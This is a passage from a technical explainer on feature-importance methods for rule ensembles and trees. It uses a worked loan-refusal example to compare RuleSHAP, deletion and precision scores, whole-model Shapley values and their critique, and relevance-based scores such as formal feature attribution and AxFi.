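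Rule 1 is "A and C", and applicant 3 has a high debt ratio (A) but not a low income (C). Before either condition is revealed, the rule has a 1/4 chance of firing. Revealing A first raises the chance to 1/2, and revealing C then cuts it to zero. If C comes first, the chance drops from 1/4 to zero, and A makes no difference. Averaged over the two orders, A gets 3/24 and C gets −9/24. The equal split with signs would give each −3/24, even though the income alone stopped the rule from firing.

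A rule with many conditions has too many orders to go through like this. Spadaccini and colleagues derive a formula that avoids them by comparing the applicant with one reference case from the data at a time. Suppose that u of the rule's conditions hold for the applicant but not for the reference case, and w hold for the reference case but not for the applicant. If any condition fails for both, no mixture of the two cases can fire the rule, and this comparison adds nothing to any score. Otherwise, their formula amounts to the following:

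- each of the u conditions gets (u − 1)! w! / (u + w)!
- each of the w conditions gets −u! (w − 1)! / (u + w)!
- conditions that hold for both get nothing

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, and 0! is 1. Averaging over the reference cases and multiplying by the rule's weight gives the Shapley values.

When the rule fires for the applicant, w is zero and the formula gives 1/u to each of the u conditions that the reference case fails.

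TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for trees, can also divide a rule's importance among its conditions if the rule is first converted into a tree. A rule with D features becomes a tree with D + 1 leaves, and TreeSHAP takes D + 1 times as long as the direct formula. RuleSHAP allows at most three features in a rule, so the direct formula is at most four times as fast. For a whole tree, the two methods take the same time and give the same values.

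Both can ignore any feature that the rule doesn't mention, because such a feature gets a score of zero and leaving it out doesn't change the other scores. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) relies on the same property to score each "and" combination separately and add up the results.

As a check on real data, Spadaccini and colleagues added four features of random noise to records from a Dutch health study and fitted RuleSHAP to 10,000 participants. All four had Shapley values near zero for both blood pressure and cholesterol. This is reassuring, but it tests the fitted model at least as much as the scores, because almost any method would give little importance to features that the model barely uses.

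### Rare conditions get more credit

Suppose a rule has k conditions, all of which hold for the applicant, and each is independent and true for half of all cases. The rule's output is 1 for this applicant and 2⁻ᵏ on average. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the two, and nothing distinguishes one condition from another, so each gets

(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)/k

Each condition's share of the importance is 1/2 for a rule with one condition, 3/8 with two and 7/24 with three. In this special case, the equal split is correct.

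Suppose a rule has two independent conditions, one true for 90% of reference cases and the other for 10%. Both hold for the applicant, so the rule fires. Of the reference cases, 81% fail only the rare condition, 1% fail only the common one, and 9% fail both. The rare condition therefore gets 0.81 plus half of 0.09, or 0.855, and the common one gets 0.01 plus half of 0.09, or 0.055.

One score is more than 15 times the other, although the rule would not have fired if either condition had failed. The difference comes entirely from the other people in the data. If the bank started lending in a town where each condition held for half of the applicants, both scores would become 3/8 for the same person under the same rule.

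The calculation is correct, and a score that depends on how common a condition is can be a good guide to what sets the applicant apart from other people. Such a score also fixes the counterexample, because x₂ < 3 now gets about 0.001 in F when the rule fires, and x₃ gets 0.5 again. In the rare case where x₂ is above 3 and x₃ is positive, x₂ gets about −0.75, which is appropriate because it alone stops the rule from firing. But an applicant would be wrong to read "0.055" as "this hardly affected the decision".

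For rules with several conditions of different frequencies, it helps to imagine that each feature reveals itself at a random time between 0 and 1. At time t, any other feature is already known with probability t. If all conditions hold for the applicant, and condition i is true for a share pᵢ of cases, its Shapley value is

(1 − pᵢ) × the average, over all times t from 0 to 1, of the product of t + (1 − t)pⱼ for every other condition j

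With two conditions at 90% and 10%, this gives 0.1 × 0.55 and 0.9 × 0.95, the same numbers as before. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) describes this way of turning the weights in Shapley's formula into an integral. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) covers a wider class of models, in which the output is a weighted sum of products with one factor per feature. Rule ensembles belong to this class because each rule is a product of conditions that are each 0 or 1. *QuadraSHAP* fills in the hidden features from whole rows of data, so they don't need to be independent of each other.

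### Adding up the loan rules

The Shapley values for a sum of rules are the sums of the values for each rule. For applicant 3:

| | A: high debt ratio | B: missed payment | C: low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 3/24 | 0 | −9/24 |
| Rule 2 | 7/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 |
| Total | 10/24 | 7/24 | −2/24 |

The totals add up to 15/24, which is the applicant's output of 1 minus the average output of 3/8. A and B have the same scores as under RuleFit, but income, which tied for first there, now scores slightly below zero. Income's score rises because it lets Rule 2 fire, but falls by more because it stops Rule 1. This applicant's income is irrelevant to the refusal, and researchers disagree about whether that makes the nonzero score wrong.

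Adding up rules is also risky because the scores explain the sum, while the applicant cares about the decision. In the original model, the sum matches the decision because at most one rule fires, so the sum is always 0 or 1. If the bank removes "not C" from Rule 2, both rules fire for people like applicant 1, and their sum is 2. The bank still refuses them a loan, as it does anyone whose sum is at least 1. But applicant 3's scores become 12/24, 9/24 and −9/24, which makes income look more than four times as protective as before, even though the model's decisions are exactly the same.

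### Deleting a condition

Instead of dividing up a rule's output, we can delete one of its conditions and see how much worse the rule gets. Sirocchi and Verda use this idea as the building block of their global scores. They define a rule's covering as the share of cases with the rule's outcome that satisfy it, and its error as the share of cases with a different outcome that satisfy it. A feature's relevance to the rule is then

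(error without the feature's conditions − error with them) × covering

We can apply this to Rule 2 using all eight combinations of the loan features as the data and the model's decisions as the outcomes. The model refuses three combinations and approves five. Rule 2 covers one of the three refusals and has no errors. Without A, it would also cover one of the five approved combinations, so A scores 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15. The same goes for B. Without "not C", the rule would cover only one more combination, which the model also refuses, so C scores zero, making this the first score in this series to give applicant 3's income zero.

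But Sirocchi and Verda compare the rules with the outcomes recorded in the data, not with the model's decisions. Suppose everyone with all three features in the bank's records repaid their loan. Deleting "not C" would then add an error to Rule 2, so income would get a positive score, even though the model refuses these people through Rule 1. The score measures how much a condition helps the rule fit the data. It would measure the model if it used the model's decisions instead.

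Even then, deletion can miss important features in two ways. It gives no importance to a feature that the rule leaves out, so applicant 1's missed payment gets none from Rule 1, though it matters exactly as much as the low income. And if two conditions in a rule always hold together, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero even if the rule needs one of them.

Sirocchi and Verda tested their combined scores by training new trees on only the five top-ranked features. Their ranking gave the best or tied-best accuracy on seven of 15 datasets, and a method that shuffles a feature's values did so on eight. Rankings by average SHAP values never came first. The test doesn't measure whether the scores match the original model, because the new trees may use the features differently.

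### Ranking conditions by precision

Greco, Slowinski and Stefanowski, in *Evaluating importance of conditions in the set of discovered rules*, score each condition by its contribution to the rule's precision (also called confidence), which is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions that have the predicted outcome. They form every rule that uses only some of the conditions, then apply the Shapley formula with precision as the value function.

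Stefanowski (2020), in *Interpretacja predykcji metod ML i DM*, analyzes a medical rule that predicts a good result of treatment if a patient's gastric juice is medium and their acid concentration is low. The full rule has a precision of 1. With only the gastric juice condition the precision is 0.167, and with only the acid condition it is 0.978. If a rule with no conditions is given a value of zero, the Shapley values are about 0.094 for gastric juice and 0.906 for acid. As with the 90% and 10% conditions, both conditions must hold for the rule to fire, but the acid condition is far more informative about the outcome.

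Stefanowski leaves open whether a rule with no conditions should start from zero or from the overall share of good results. The choice can change whether a condition's score is positive or negative. If more than about 19% of all patients had a good result, starting from that share would make the gastric juice score negative.

The same thing happens to applicant 3's income. Scoring the conditions of Rule 2 by precision, again with the model's decisions as the outcomes, gives A 13/24, B 10/24 and "not C" 1/24 if the starting value is zero. If the starting value is the overall refusal rate of 3/8, the scores are 10/24, 7/24 and −2/24, the same as the totals from adding up the two rules. They match because Rule 2 mentions every feature, and the precision of each shorter rule is the share of applicants with those values whom the model refuses, which is also the model's expected output for those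 applicants.

Stefanowski also gives the Banzhaf value, which weights every subset of the other conditions equally instead of averaging over orders as the Shapley value does. For a three-condition rule about knee injuries, both methods rank the conditions in the same order. Their numbers usually differ, and Banzhaf values need not add up to the quantity being divided. When Rule 2 fires, each of its conditions has a Banzhaf value of 9/32 instead of 7/24, and the total is 27/32 instead of 28/32.

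Both methods need the precision of every shorter rule, and a rule with m conditions has 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty combinations of them. The software package RuleXAI uses a shortcut that takes the quality of the full rule, subtracts its quality without the condition, adds the quality of the condition alone, and divides the result by m. With precision as the measure of quality, Rule 2's conditions would get 5/12, 4/12 and 1/12, in the same order as before. The package's documentation reports an average correlation of 0.918 between the rankings from the full and shortened formulas on 36 classification datasets. According to the documentation, a negative value indicates that a condition is at least partly redundant. However, a redundant condition can also get a positive score, as "not C" does in the loan example when the empty rule starts from zero. *SHARQ* (2024) scores an attribute value across a whole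 set of rules, and the computation needed for its exact formula grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the worst case.

For applicant 3, the main scores compare as follows. The last two rows use the model's decisions as the outcomes.

| Score | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 10/24 | 7/24 | 10/24 | How far are the rules that mention this feature from their average output? |
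| Shapley values, both rules added | 10/24 | 7/24 | −2/24 | How much does learning this feature's value change the expected sum of the rules? |
| Deletion from Rule 2 | 1/15 | 1/15 | 0 | How many more wrong cases would the rule catch without this condition? |
| Precision of Rule 2, starting from zero | 13/24 | 10/24 | 1/24 | How much does this condition add to the rule's precision? |

None of these asks directly whether changing the feature would change the applicant's decision.

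Maszczyk, Kozielski and Sikora, in *Rule-based approximation of black-box classifiers for tabular data*, train rules to copy the decisions of a more complex model, then use RuleXAI to rank the conditions of the rules that fire. In one example, two rules about colour intensity, alcohol and flavanoids explain how a model classified a wine. But Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, warn that such a copy may base its decisions on different features from the original. When Maszczyk and colleagues compared the three most important features of the original models and their copies on 31 datasets, at least two usually matched. The third feature could therefore be wrong for the original model even if the ranking described the rules perfectly.

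## Shapley values for the whole model and the dispute over irrelevant features

Most people who use Shapley values compute them for the output of the whole model rather than for each rule, usually with SHAP, a tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. For the original loan model, both approaches give the same scores. Scoring the whole model has the clear advantage of using only the model's decisions, so deleting "not C" from Rule 2 no longer changes any score. But applicant 3's irrelevant income still gets −2/24, and some researchers treat scores like this as proof that the method is unsound.

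### The formula and its axioms

Write v(S) for the value of knowing only the features in a set S, and n for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so this is still an average over orders. With three features, the weight is 1/3 if i comes first or last and 1/6 for each of the two sets with one other feature.

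Let the output be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and let A, B and C be independent and each true for half of all applicants. For applicant 1, who has all three, v(S) is then the chance of a refusal given the known features:

| Known features | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The scores follow directly:

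A: 1/3 × (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 11/24

B: 1/3 × (1/2 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = 2/24

C has the same role as B here, so it also gets 2/24. The scores sum to 1 − 3/8 = 15/24, as applicant 3's did.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of knowing everything minus the value of knowing nothing.
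- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each score is the sum of the two corresponding scores.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which breaks v into pieces. Each piece belongs to one group of features and contributes a fixed amount once the whole group is known. By the null player axiom, features outside the group get none of that amount, and by symmetry and efficiency the members share it equally. By linearity, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. Applicant 1's pieces are 9/24 for A alone, 3/24 each for B alone, C alone, {A, B} and {A, C}, and −3/24 each for {B, C} and {A, B, C}. A therefore gets 9/24, plus half of 3/24 from each of {A, B} and {A, C}, minus a third of 3/24 from {A, B, C}, which is 11/24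 again.

The same calculation for the other applicants gives:

| Applicant | A: high debt ratio | B: missed payment | C: low income | Irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 | none |
| 2 | 10/24 | −2/24 | 7/24 | B |
| 3 | 10/24 | 7/24 | −2/24 | C |

Applicant 2 missed no payments, and given the other two features, a different payment record would not have changed the prediction. The record still has a negative Shapley value because it affects the chance of refusal when income is unknown. Among applicants with a high debt ratio, that chance is 3/4, and it falls to 1/2 for those who also missed no payments.

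We therefore can't tell from the size of a score whether a feature is relevant. Applicant 1's low income is relevant and applicant 2's clean record is not, but both scores have an absolute value of 2/24.

### What stands in for an unknown feature

The axioms don't specify v, and the loan model can't run on an applicant whose income is blank, so something has to stand in for the missing value. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, define the three common choices. In each definition, x is the case to explain and f is the model.

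- Baseline: v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere), where r is one fixed reference case.
- Interventional: v(S) = the average of f(x on S, z elsewhere) over background cases z.
- Conditional: v(S) = the average of f(z) over only those cases z that match x on S.

A natural baseline for a lender is somebody with none of the three problems. Compared with this person, applicant 2 gets 1/2 each for the debt ratio and the income, and zero for the payment record because both people have the same one. If the reference person has missed a payment but has no other problem, the scores become 5/6 for the debt ratio, 1/3 for the income and −1/6 for the payment record.

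Because Shapley values are linear, an interventional score is the average of the baseline scores over all background cases. The loan model has eight possible background cases, and six of them give applicant 2's payment record a score of zero. The other two are people who missed a payment and don't have a low income. The one with a high debt ratio gives a score of −1/2 and the one without gives −1/6, so the average over all eight cases is the −2/24 in the table. Applicant 2's clean record gets credit only by comparison with people whose payment record can decide their application.

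Changing the background population can reverse the ranking. Suppose 90% of applicants have a high debt ratio, while missed payments and low incomes are still independent and each affect half of them.

| What applicant 2 is compared with | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations, equally common | 0.417 | −0.083 | 0.292 |
| One person with none of the problems | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| One person with only a missed payment | 0.833 | −0.167 | 0.333 |
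| A population in which 90% have high debts | 0.083 | −0.117 | 0.358 |

The person, the rules and the refusal are the same in every row. In the last row, the irrelevant payment record has a larger score (ignoring the sign) than the debt ratio, which is necessary for the refusal. As in a single rule, a very common condition gets a small score.

Interventional and conditional scores agree when the features are independent, as in all the loan examples so far, but they can differ sharply when features are correlated. Suppose the bank also records whether each applicant has an overdraft. No rule mentions overdrafts, but in the data everyone with a high debt ratio has one and nobody else does. Applicant 1's scores are then:

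| Value function | A: high debt ratio | Overdraft | B: missed payment | C: low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 11/24 | 0 | 2/24 | 2/24 |
| Conditional | 7/32 | 7/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 |

The conditional version puts the overdraft in a tie for first, although the model doesn't use it, because knowing whether an applicant has an overdraft reveals whether their debt ratio is high. The interventional version gives the overdraft zero, but it requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as a high debt ratio without an overdraft. Whether to allow such combinations also mattered for sufficient sets. If the bank assumes that overdrafts and high debt ratios always occur together among all possible applicants, then an overdraft and a missed payment together guarantee a refusal, and the overdraft becomes relevant.

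The interventional version seems the safer default for explaining what a set of rules did, since it always gives zero to a feature that appears in no rule. This guarantee covers only features that the model never uses for any applicant, which excludes Applicant 2's payment record because it appears in the rules.

### What exact scores cost

A model with n features has 2ⁿ sets of known features, and computing v may require a separate average for each set. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features for a model with no structure to exploit. Beyond that, a program can sample random orders, but halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples.

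TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees to compute exact scores in time proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline and interventional scores are tractable for single trees and for ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, even under a broad class of distributions with correlated features. The conditional version is NP-hard for the same models when the probabilities come from a dataset. Marzouk and colleagues also show that even the baseline version is NP-hard for ensembles that decide by vote, such as random forest classifiers.

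Shapley values are linear, which largely explains why they are easier to compute for ensembles that add their trees' outputs than for those that take a majority vote. When the outputs are added, the ensemble's Shapley values are the sums of the trees' values, so a program can compute them one tree at a time. A majority vote is not a sum, because an extra vote changes the result only when the count is close. A bank could explain the forest's vote count instead of its decision, which is easier to compute but has the same drawback as explaining a sum of rules.

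### When the irrelevant feature comes first

The case against Shapley values as explanations comes mainly from Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva. They began by comparing the output of the SHAP tool with exact values, which a 2021 algorithm had made possible to compute for certain Boolean circuits. As they report in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. That could have been a complaint about one program's approximations. But when they checked the exact values against sufficient sets, these didn't match either. Their argument runs as follows:

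1. An irrelevant feature belongs to no sufficient set and no change set, so nobody ever needs it to keep the decision or to change it.
2. A faithful importance score should therefore give nothing to irrelevant features and something to relevant ones.
3. For some models and cases, exact Shapley values give irrelevant features a nonzero score and relevant features zero.
4. People who rely on these values will therefore sometimes look into features that don't matter and overlook features that do.

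*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) proves by example that an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value. Its decision tree has four yes/no features and outputs 1 exactly when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. In the case to explain, all four features are 0, so the output is 0. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone would change the output to 1, but changing feature 1 alone would not. Features 2, 3 and 4 form the only minimal sufficient set for this output, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 scores 0.1719, while features 2, 3 and 4 score −0.1198 each.

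Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every function of four yes/no features, except the two that always give the same output. This left 65,534 functions, each with 16 cases.

| Problem | Functions with at least one such case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
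| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% |

These percentages make the worst errors look more common than they are, because a function counts if even one of its 16 cases is bad. An irrelevant feature ranked first in 1,664 of about 1.05 million cases (0.16%) and outranked a relevant one in at most a tenth of cases. The list also includes every possible function, most of which look nothing like a policy that a bank or clinic would adopt.

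Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, therefore tested models published by others. One was the meningitis tree that diagnoses any patient over five from a rural area. For 151 of its 768 possible inputs (19.7%), an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. The figure was about 17% for a textbook tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. It ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% for decision diagrams (like trees, but with branches that can rejoin) built from five public datasets.

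In one case from the meningitis tree, the patient is over five, lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). Age and rural residence together guarantee the diagnosis, as do age and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, but its score is −0.1428, about three times as large in magnitude as the scores for residence and vomiting (0.0449 each). A doctor reading down the list would see petechiae before either of them.

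These results are closer to practice than the search over all functions, but they are still calculated as if every combination of values were equally common, even though some of the 768 inputs may describe patients no clinic will see.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of features from four up, there is a function for which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley score. Its smallest example of a relevant feature with a score of zero is a function of three features. The output equals feature 1 when feature 3 is 0 and feature 2 when feature 3 is 1. When all three are 1, features 2 and 3 together guarantee an output of 1, so feature 3 is relevant. But learning its value raises the expected output by 1/4 if only feature 2 is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only feature 1 is known. These changes cancel, and learning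 it has no effect when neither or both of the other features are known, so its score is zero.

Could all this be a side effect of treating yes/no decisions as numbers? Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that it isn't, using models with a numerical output. Their simplest example has two yes/no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
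|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, and feature 2 is irrelevant. With all rows equally common, the average output is 0. It becomes 1 if only feature 1 is known and 2 if only feature 2 is known. Feature 1 therefore adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 adds 2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is 1 even though it is irrelevant.

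A model that jumps from −5 to 3 may seem contrived, so Létoffé and colleagues also build smooth versions. A function is Lipschitz-continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Researchers use this property to make models robust against small manipulations. Létoffé and colleagues construct a Lipschitz-continuous function with the same pattern of averages as the table, so a relevant feature again scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't. They then show how to smooth the function further so that it can be differentiated any chosen number of times.

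Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) had earlier raised a related complaint about trees in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*. They argue that a feature should score zero for a case if the model doesn't test it on that case's path. TreeSHAP doesn't guarantee this, because its averages include branches that the case never enters. In a random forest trained on the gene activity of breast cancer patients, genes that the forest hadn't used for a patient could have scores as large as that patient's average score.

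Their alternative value function follows the case down the tree, stops at the first test of an unknown feature, and takes the average output at that point. This helps only to the extent that the features on the path are the relevant ones. In the loan tree, it would give zero to applicant 1's missed payment, which is relevant but not on the path, and 1/24 to applicant 3's income, which is on the path but irrelevant.

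### What the scores do measure

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and the reviews are public. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. The calculations are easy to check, and the loan model is enough to confirm that irrelevant features can get nonzero scores. The dispute is about the second step of the argument, that a faithful score must follow relevance.

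The Shapley axioms don't require an irrelevant feature to score zero. They require that of a null player, which adds nothing to *any* set of known features, whereas an irrelevant feature can add something to sets that leave out important information. Applicant 2's payment record is irrelevant, but it changes the expected decision when the income is unknown. It is therefore not a null player, and its score of −2/24 breaks no axiom.

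Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain the wider point in *Null importance*, though not in reply to this criticism. They compare definitions of an unimportant feature and find that a score of zero means different things under different value functions. With a conditional value function, the score reflects what a feature reveals about the output, including through other features, so 7/32 is a sensible score for the overdraft. With a value function based on prediction error, the score reflects how much a feature helps to predict outcomes. They also stress that the null player axiom gives every null player a score of zero, but a feature that is not a null player may also score zero because its effects cancel.

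One objection to Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier papers is that relevance and Shapley values may measure different things. They reply that they would be mystified if the scores had any meaning that didn't mislead people, given examples in which an irrelevant feature ranks first and a decisive one gets zero. They also quote a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who helped introduce Shapley values into this field, which states that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The counterexamples refute that statement if "influence" has its everyday meaning, but if it means adding something to at least one set, the statement is just the null player axiom.

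The scores have a meaning even in the four-feature tree. Before any feature is known, the chance that the output is 1 is 3/16. Learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles that chance to 3/8, because the output is never 1 when feature 1 is 1. The feature's positive score correctly reflects this increase. But the output here was 0, and many people would wrongly read the top entry in its explanation as a reason for that output.

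The two-feature table is harder for defenders of Shapley values to answer. Feature 1 fixes the output at 1 whatever the value of feature 2, and many people would call that complete control. But a Shapley value measures only how far a feature moves the expected output up or down, on average. Fixing the output raises the expected output from some starting points and lowers it from others, so these changes can cancel in the average. When they do, the feature's control over the output can't be recovered from the score.

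Exact cancellation seems a smaller practical worry than nonzero scores for irrelevant features. In the example where feature 3 selects between the other two, its score is zero only if those two features are equally common, and a slight difference in the background data would give it some score (perhaps a tiny one). By contrast, if a, b and c are the shares of the population with each loan problem, and the three are independent, the score of applicant 2's payment record is

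−b(1 − c)(2a + 1)/6

This is never zero as long as some people miss payments and some don't have low incomes. A bank cannot get rid of it by collecting better data.

Another objection is that a single baseline might work better than an average. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their first experiments, baselines caused far more problems for yes/no functions. The loan model is an exception because a further problem can never turn a refusal into an approval. In any model with this property, comparing a refused applicant with somebody who has no problems gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero and every relevant one a positive score, because v(S) is then 1 if the features in S guarantee the refusal and 0 otherwise.

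Huang and Marques-Silva are right that a ranking by Shapley value is not a list of what the decision depended on, and a bank that presents it as one will mislead some applicants. But their examples do not fully support their conclusion that the concept is "fundamentally flawed". Applicant 2's −2/24 is a correct average over comparisons with other people, but the bank would be wrong to tell the applicant that a clean payment record made a difference to this refusal.

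Marques-Silva and Huang suggest that the problem comes from the sets of features included in the average. In the games Shapley studied, any group of players can form a coalition, but some sets of features perhaps shouldn't count in an explanation. One possible remedy is to keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a value function that indicates only whether the known features guarantee the decision.

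## Importance scores computed from sufficient sets

A score can ignore irrelevant features without using Shapley's formula. The simplest way is to score each feature by the share of a case's sufficient sets that contain it, which Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) call formal feature attribution (FFA) in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*. Applicant 1's sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, so the high debt ratio (A) scores 1, and the missed payment (B) and low income (C) score 1/2 each. Applicant 2 has only {A, C}, so A and C score 1 each and the clean payment record scores 0.

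FFA is therefore zero for every irrelevant feature and above zero for every relevant one. A score of 1 means the feature is necessary. Deleting "not C" from Rule 2 does not change any FFA score, just as it does not change the Shapley values for the whole model.

Yu and colleagues give an example from a small ensemble of trees that predicts whether people have a low income. For a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales for at most 40 hours a week, the sufficient sets are {education, hours} and {education, marital status}. Education is in both sets, so it scores 1, while hours and marital status each score 1/2. LIME and SHAP both assigned some importance to his family relationship, which is irrelevant, and failed to identify education as the most important feature. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies FFA to finite automata,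 which read a string of symbols and accept or reject it.

### Small sets and large sets

FFA ignores the size of the sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score over 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old who meets all these conditions has three sufficient sets: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Each feature is in one of them, so all four get an FFA of 1/3, although the credit score guarantees approval by itself and age doesn't.

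Yu and colleagues also offer a size-weighted FFA, in which the members of each sufficient set share one point equally and a feature's score is its average over all the sets. Age and purpose then get 1/6 each, and the credit score and bank balance get 1/3 each. Biradar and colleagues add the responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the feature. It gives age and purpose 1/2 each, and the credit score and bank balance 1 each. For applicant 1, however, it gives all three features 1/2, so the necessary debt ratio no longer scores higher than the other two.

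Biradar and colleagues prove that each of the three scores is the only one to satisfy a particular list of axioms (for the first two, before dividing by the number of sets). But the lists for the plain and weighted counts differ only in what the scores must add up to, which is the combined size of the sufficient sets for the plain count and the number of sets for the weighted count. It is hard to see why an applicant would prefer either total.

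They also tested the scores on models built to hide their bias. One model predicted a defendant's risk score from race alone when the input looked realistic, and from two made-up features when it didn't. SHAP, which queries many unrealistic inputs, ranked race first for 42% of defendants, while the plain and weighted counts did so for 87%. The responsibility index ranked race first for 95%, but because of ties it also ranked each made-up feature first for about 61%.

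### Shapley values for a guarantee

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the faults of SHAP scores on the value function, not on Shapley's formula. They replace the average output with

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise.

In each order of the features, the feature that makes the set sufficient gets one point. For applicant 1, A does this in four of the six orders, when it comes second or third. When A comes first, the second feature, B or C, gets the point. The scores are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. Applicant 2's scores are 1/2 for A, 0 for B and 1/2 for C.

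Irrelevant features score zero. If adding feature i to a set S creates a guarantee, the enlarged set contains a sufficient set that includes i, because otherwise S would already have guaranteed the decision. So i is relevant. An irrelevant feature therefore never creates a guarantee, which makes it a null player.

Relevant features can't score zero either. Each one completes the guarantee for at least one set, and learning more features never breaks a guarantee, so no negative contribution can cancel the positive one. In the two-feature table where ordinary Shapley values gave 0 to the feature that fixed the output and 1 to the irrelevant one, the new scores are reversed. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that value functions like this one also work when the outputs are categories, which have no meaningful average.

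*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) studies which records in a database are responsible for the answer to a query, and proves that any weighted count of minimal sets is the Shapley value of some value function. The same is true for feature importance. Size-weighted FFA, for example, is the Shapley value when v(S) is the share of sufficient sets that lie wholly inside S. This gives a reason to doubt the objection of Marques-Silva and colleagues that FFA and its relatives are not Shapley values.

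### Credit for partial progress

An all-or-nothing value function assigns no more value to knowing only applicant 1's missed payment (B) than to knowing nothing. But the refusal has two change sets, {A} and {B, C}, and holding B fixed rules out the second, so only a change to A can reverse the decision. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes scores called AxFi that count ruling out a change set as progress.

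For each change set Y, let w(Y) be the number of inputs that reverse the decision by changing every feature in Y and no others. Fixing any feature in Y rules out all of these inputs. If there are n change sets, the value function is

v(S) = 1/n × the sum of w(Y) over all change sets Y that share a feature with S.

Shapley's formula then divides each weight equally among the members of its change set, so a feature's score is

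1/n × the sum of w(Y)/|Y| over all change sets Y that contain it.

Both of applicant 1's change sets have weight 1, because a yes/no feature can change in only one way. So A scores 1/2, and B and C score 1/4 each.

The weights make a difference in an example from Huang and colleagues with three features, two of which have three possible values. In the case they explain, every pair of features is both a sufficient set and a change set, so FFA and the guarantee-based Shapley value each give all three features the same score. But there are four ways to reverse the decision by changing features 1 and 3, two by changing 2 and 3, and one by changing 1 and 2. The AxFi scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 5/6, 1/2 and 1.

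Counting inputs can rank a necessary feature below the others. Suppose the bank in the loan model records income in ten bands, seven of them above 30,000, and keeps the same rules. Applicant 1's missed payment and income can now change together in seven ways that reverse the refusal. These two features score 7/4 each, while the debt ratio, the only necessary feature, still scores 1/2. The program that Huang and colleagues wrote avoids this by using the share of combinations that reverse the decision instead. That gives 1/4 to the debt ratio and 7/80 to each of the other two features. With yes/no income, those two would each have scored 1/16, so the way the bank records income still affects the scores.

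### The same relevant features, different numbers

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly et al., 2026) compares several ways of turning a value function into scores. The simplest, leave-one-out, scores a feature as the value of knowing all the features minus the value of knowing all but that one. If the value function is the guarantee, a necessary feature scores 1 and any other feature scores 0.

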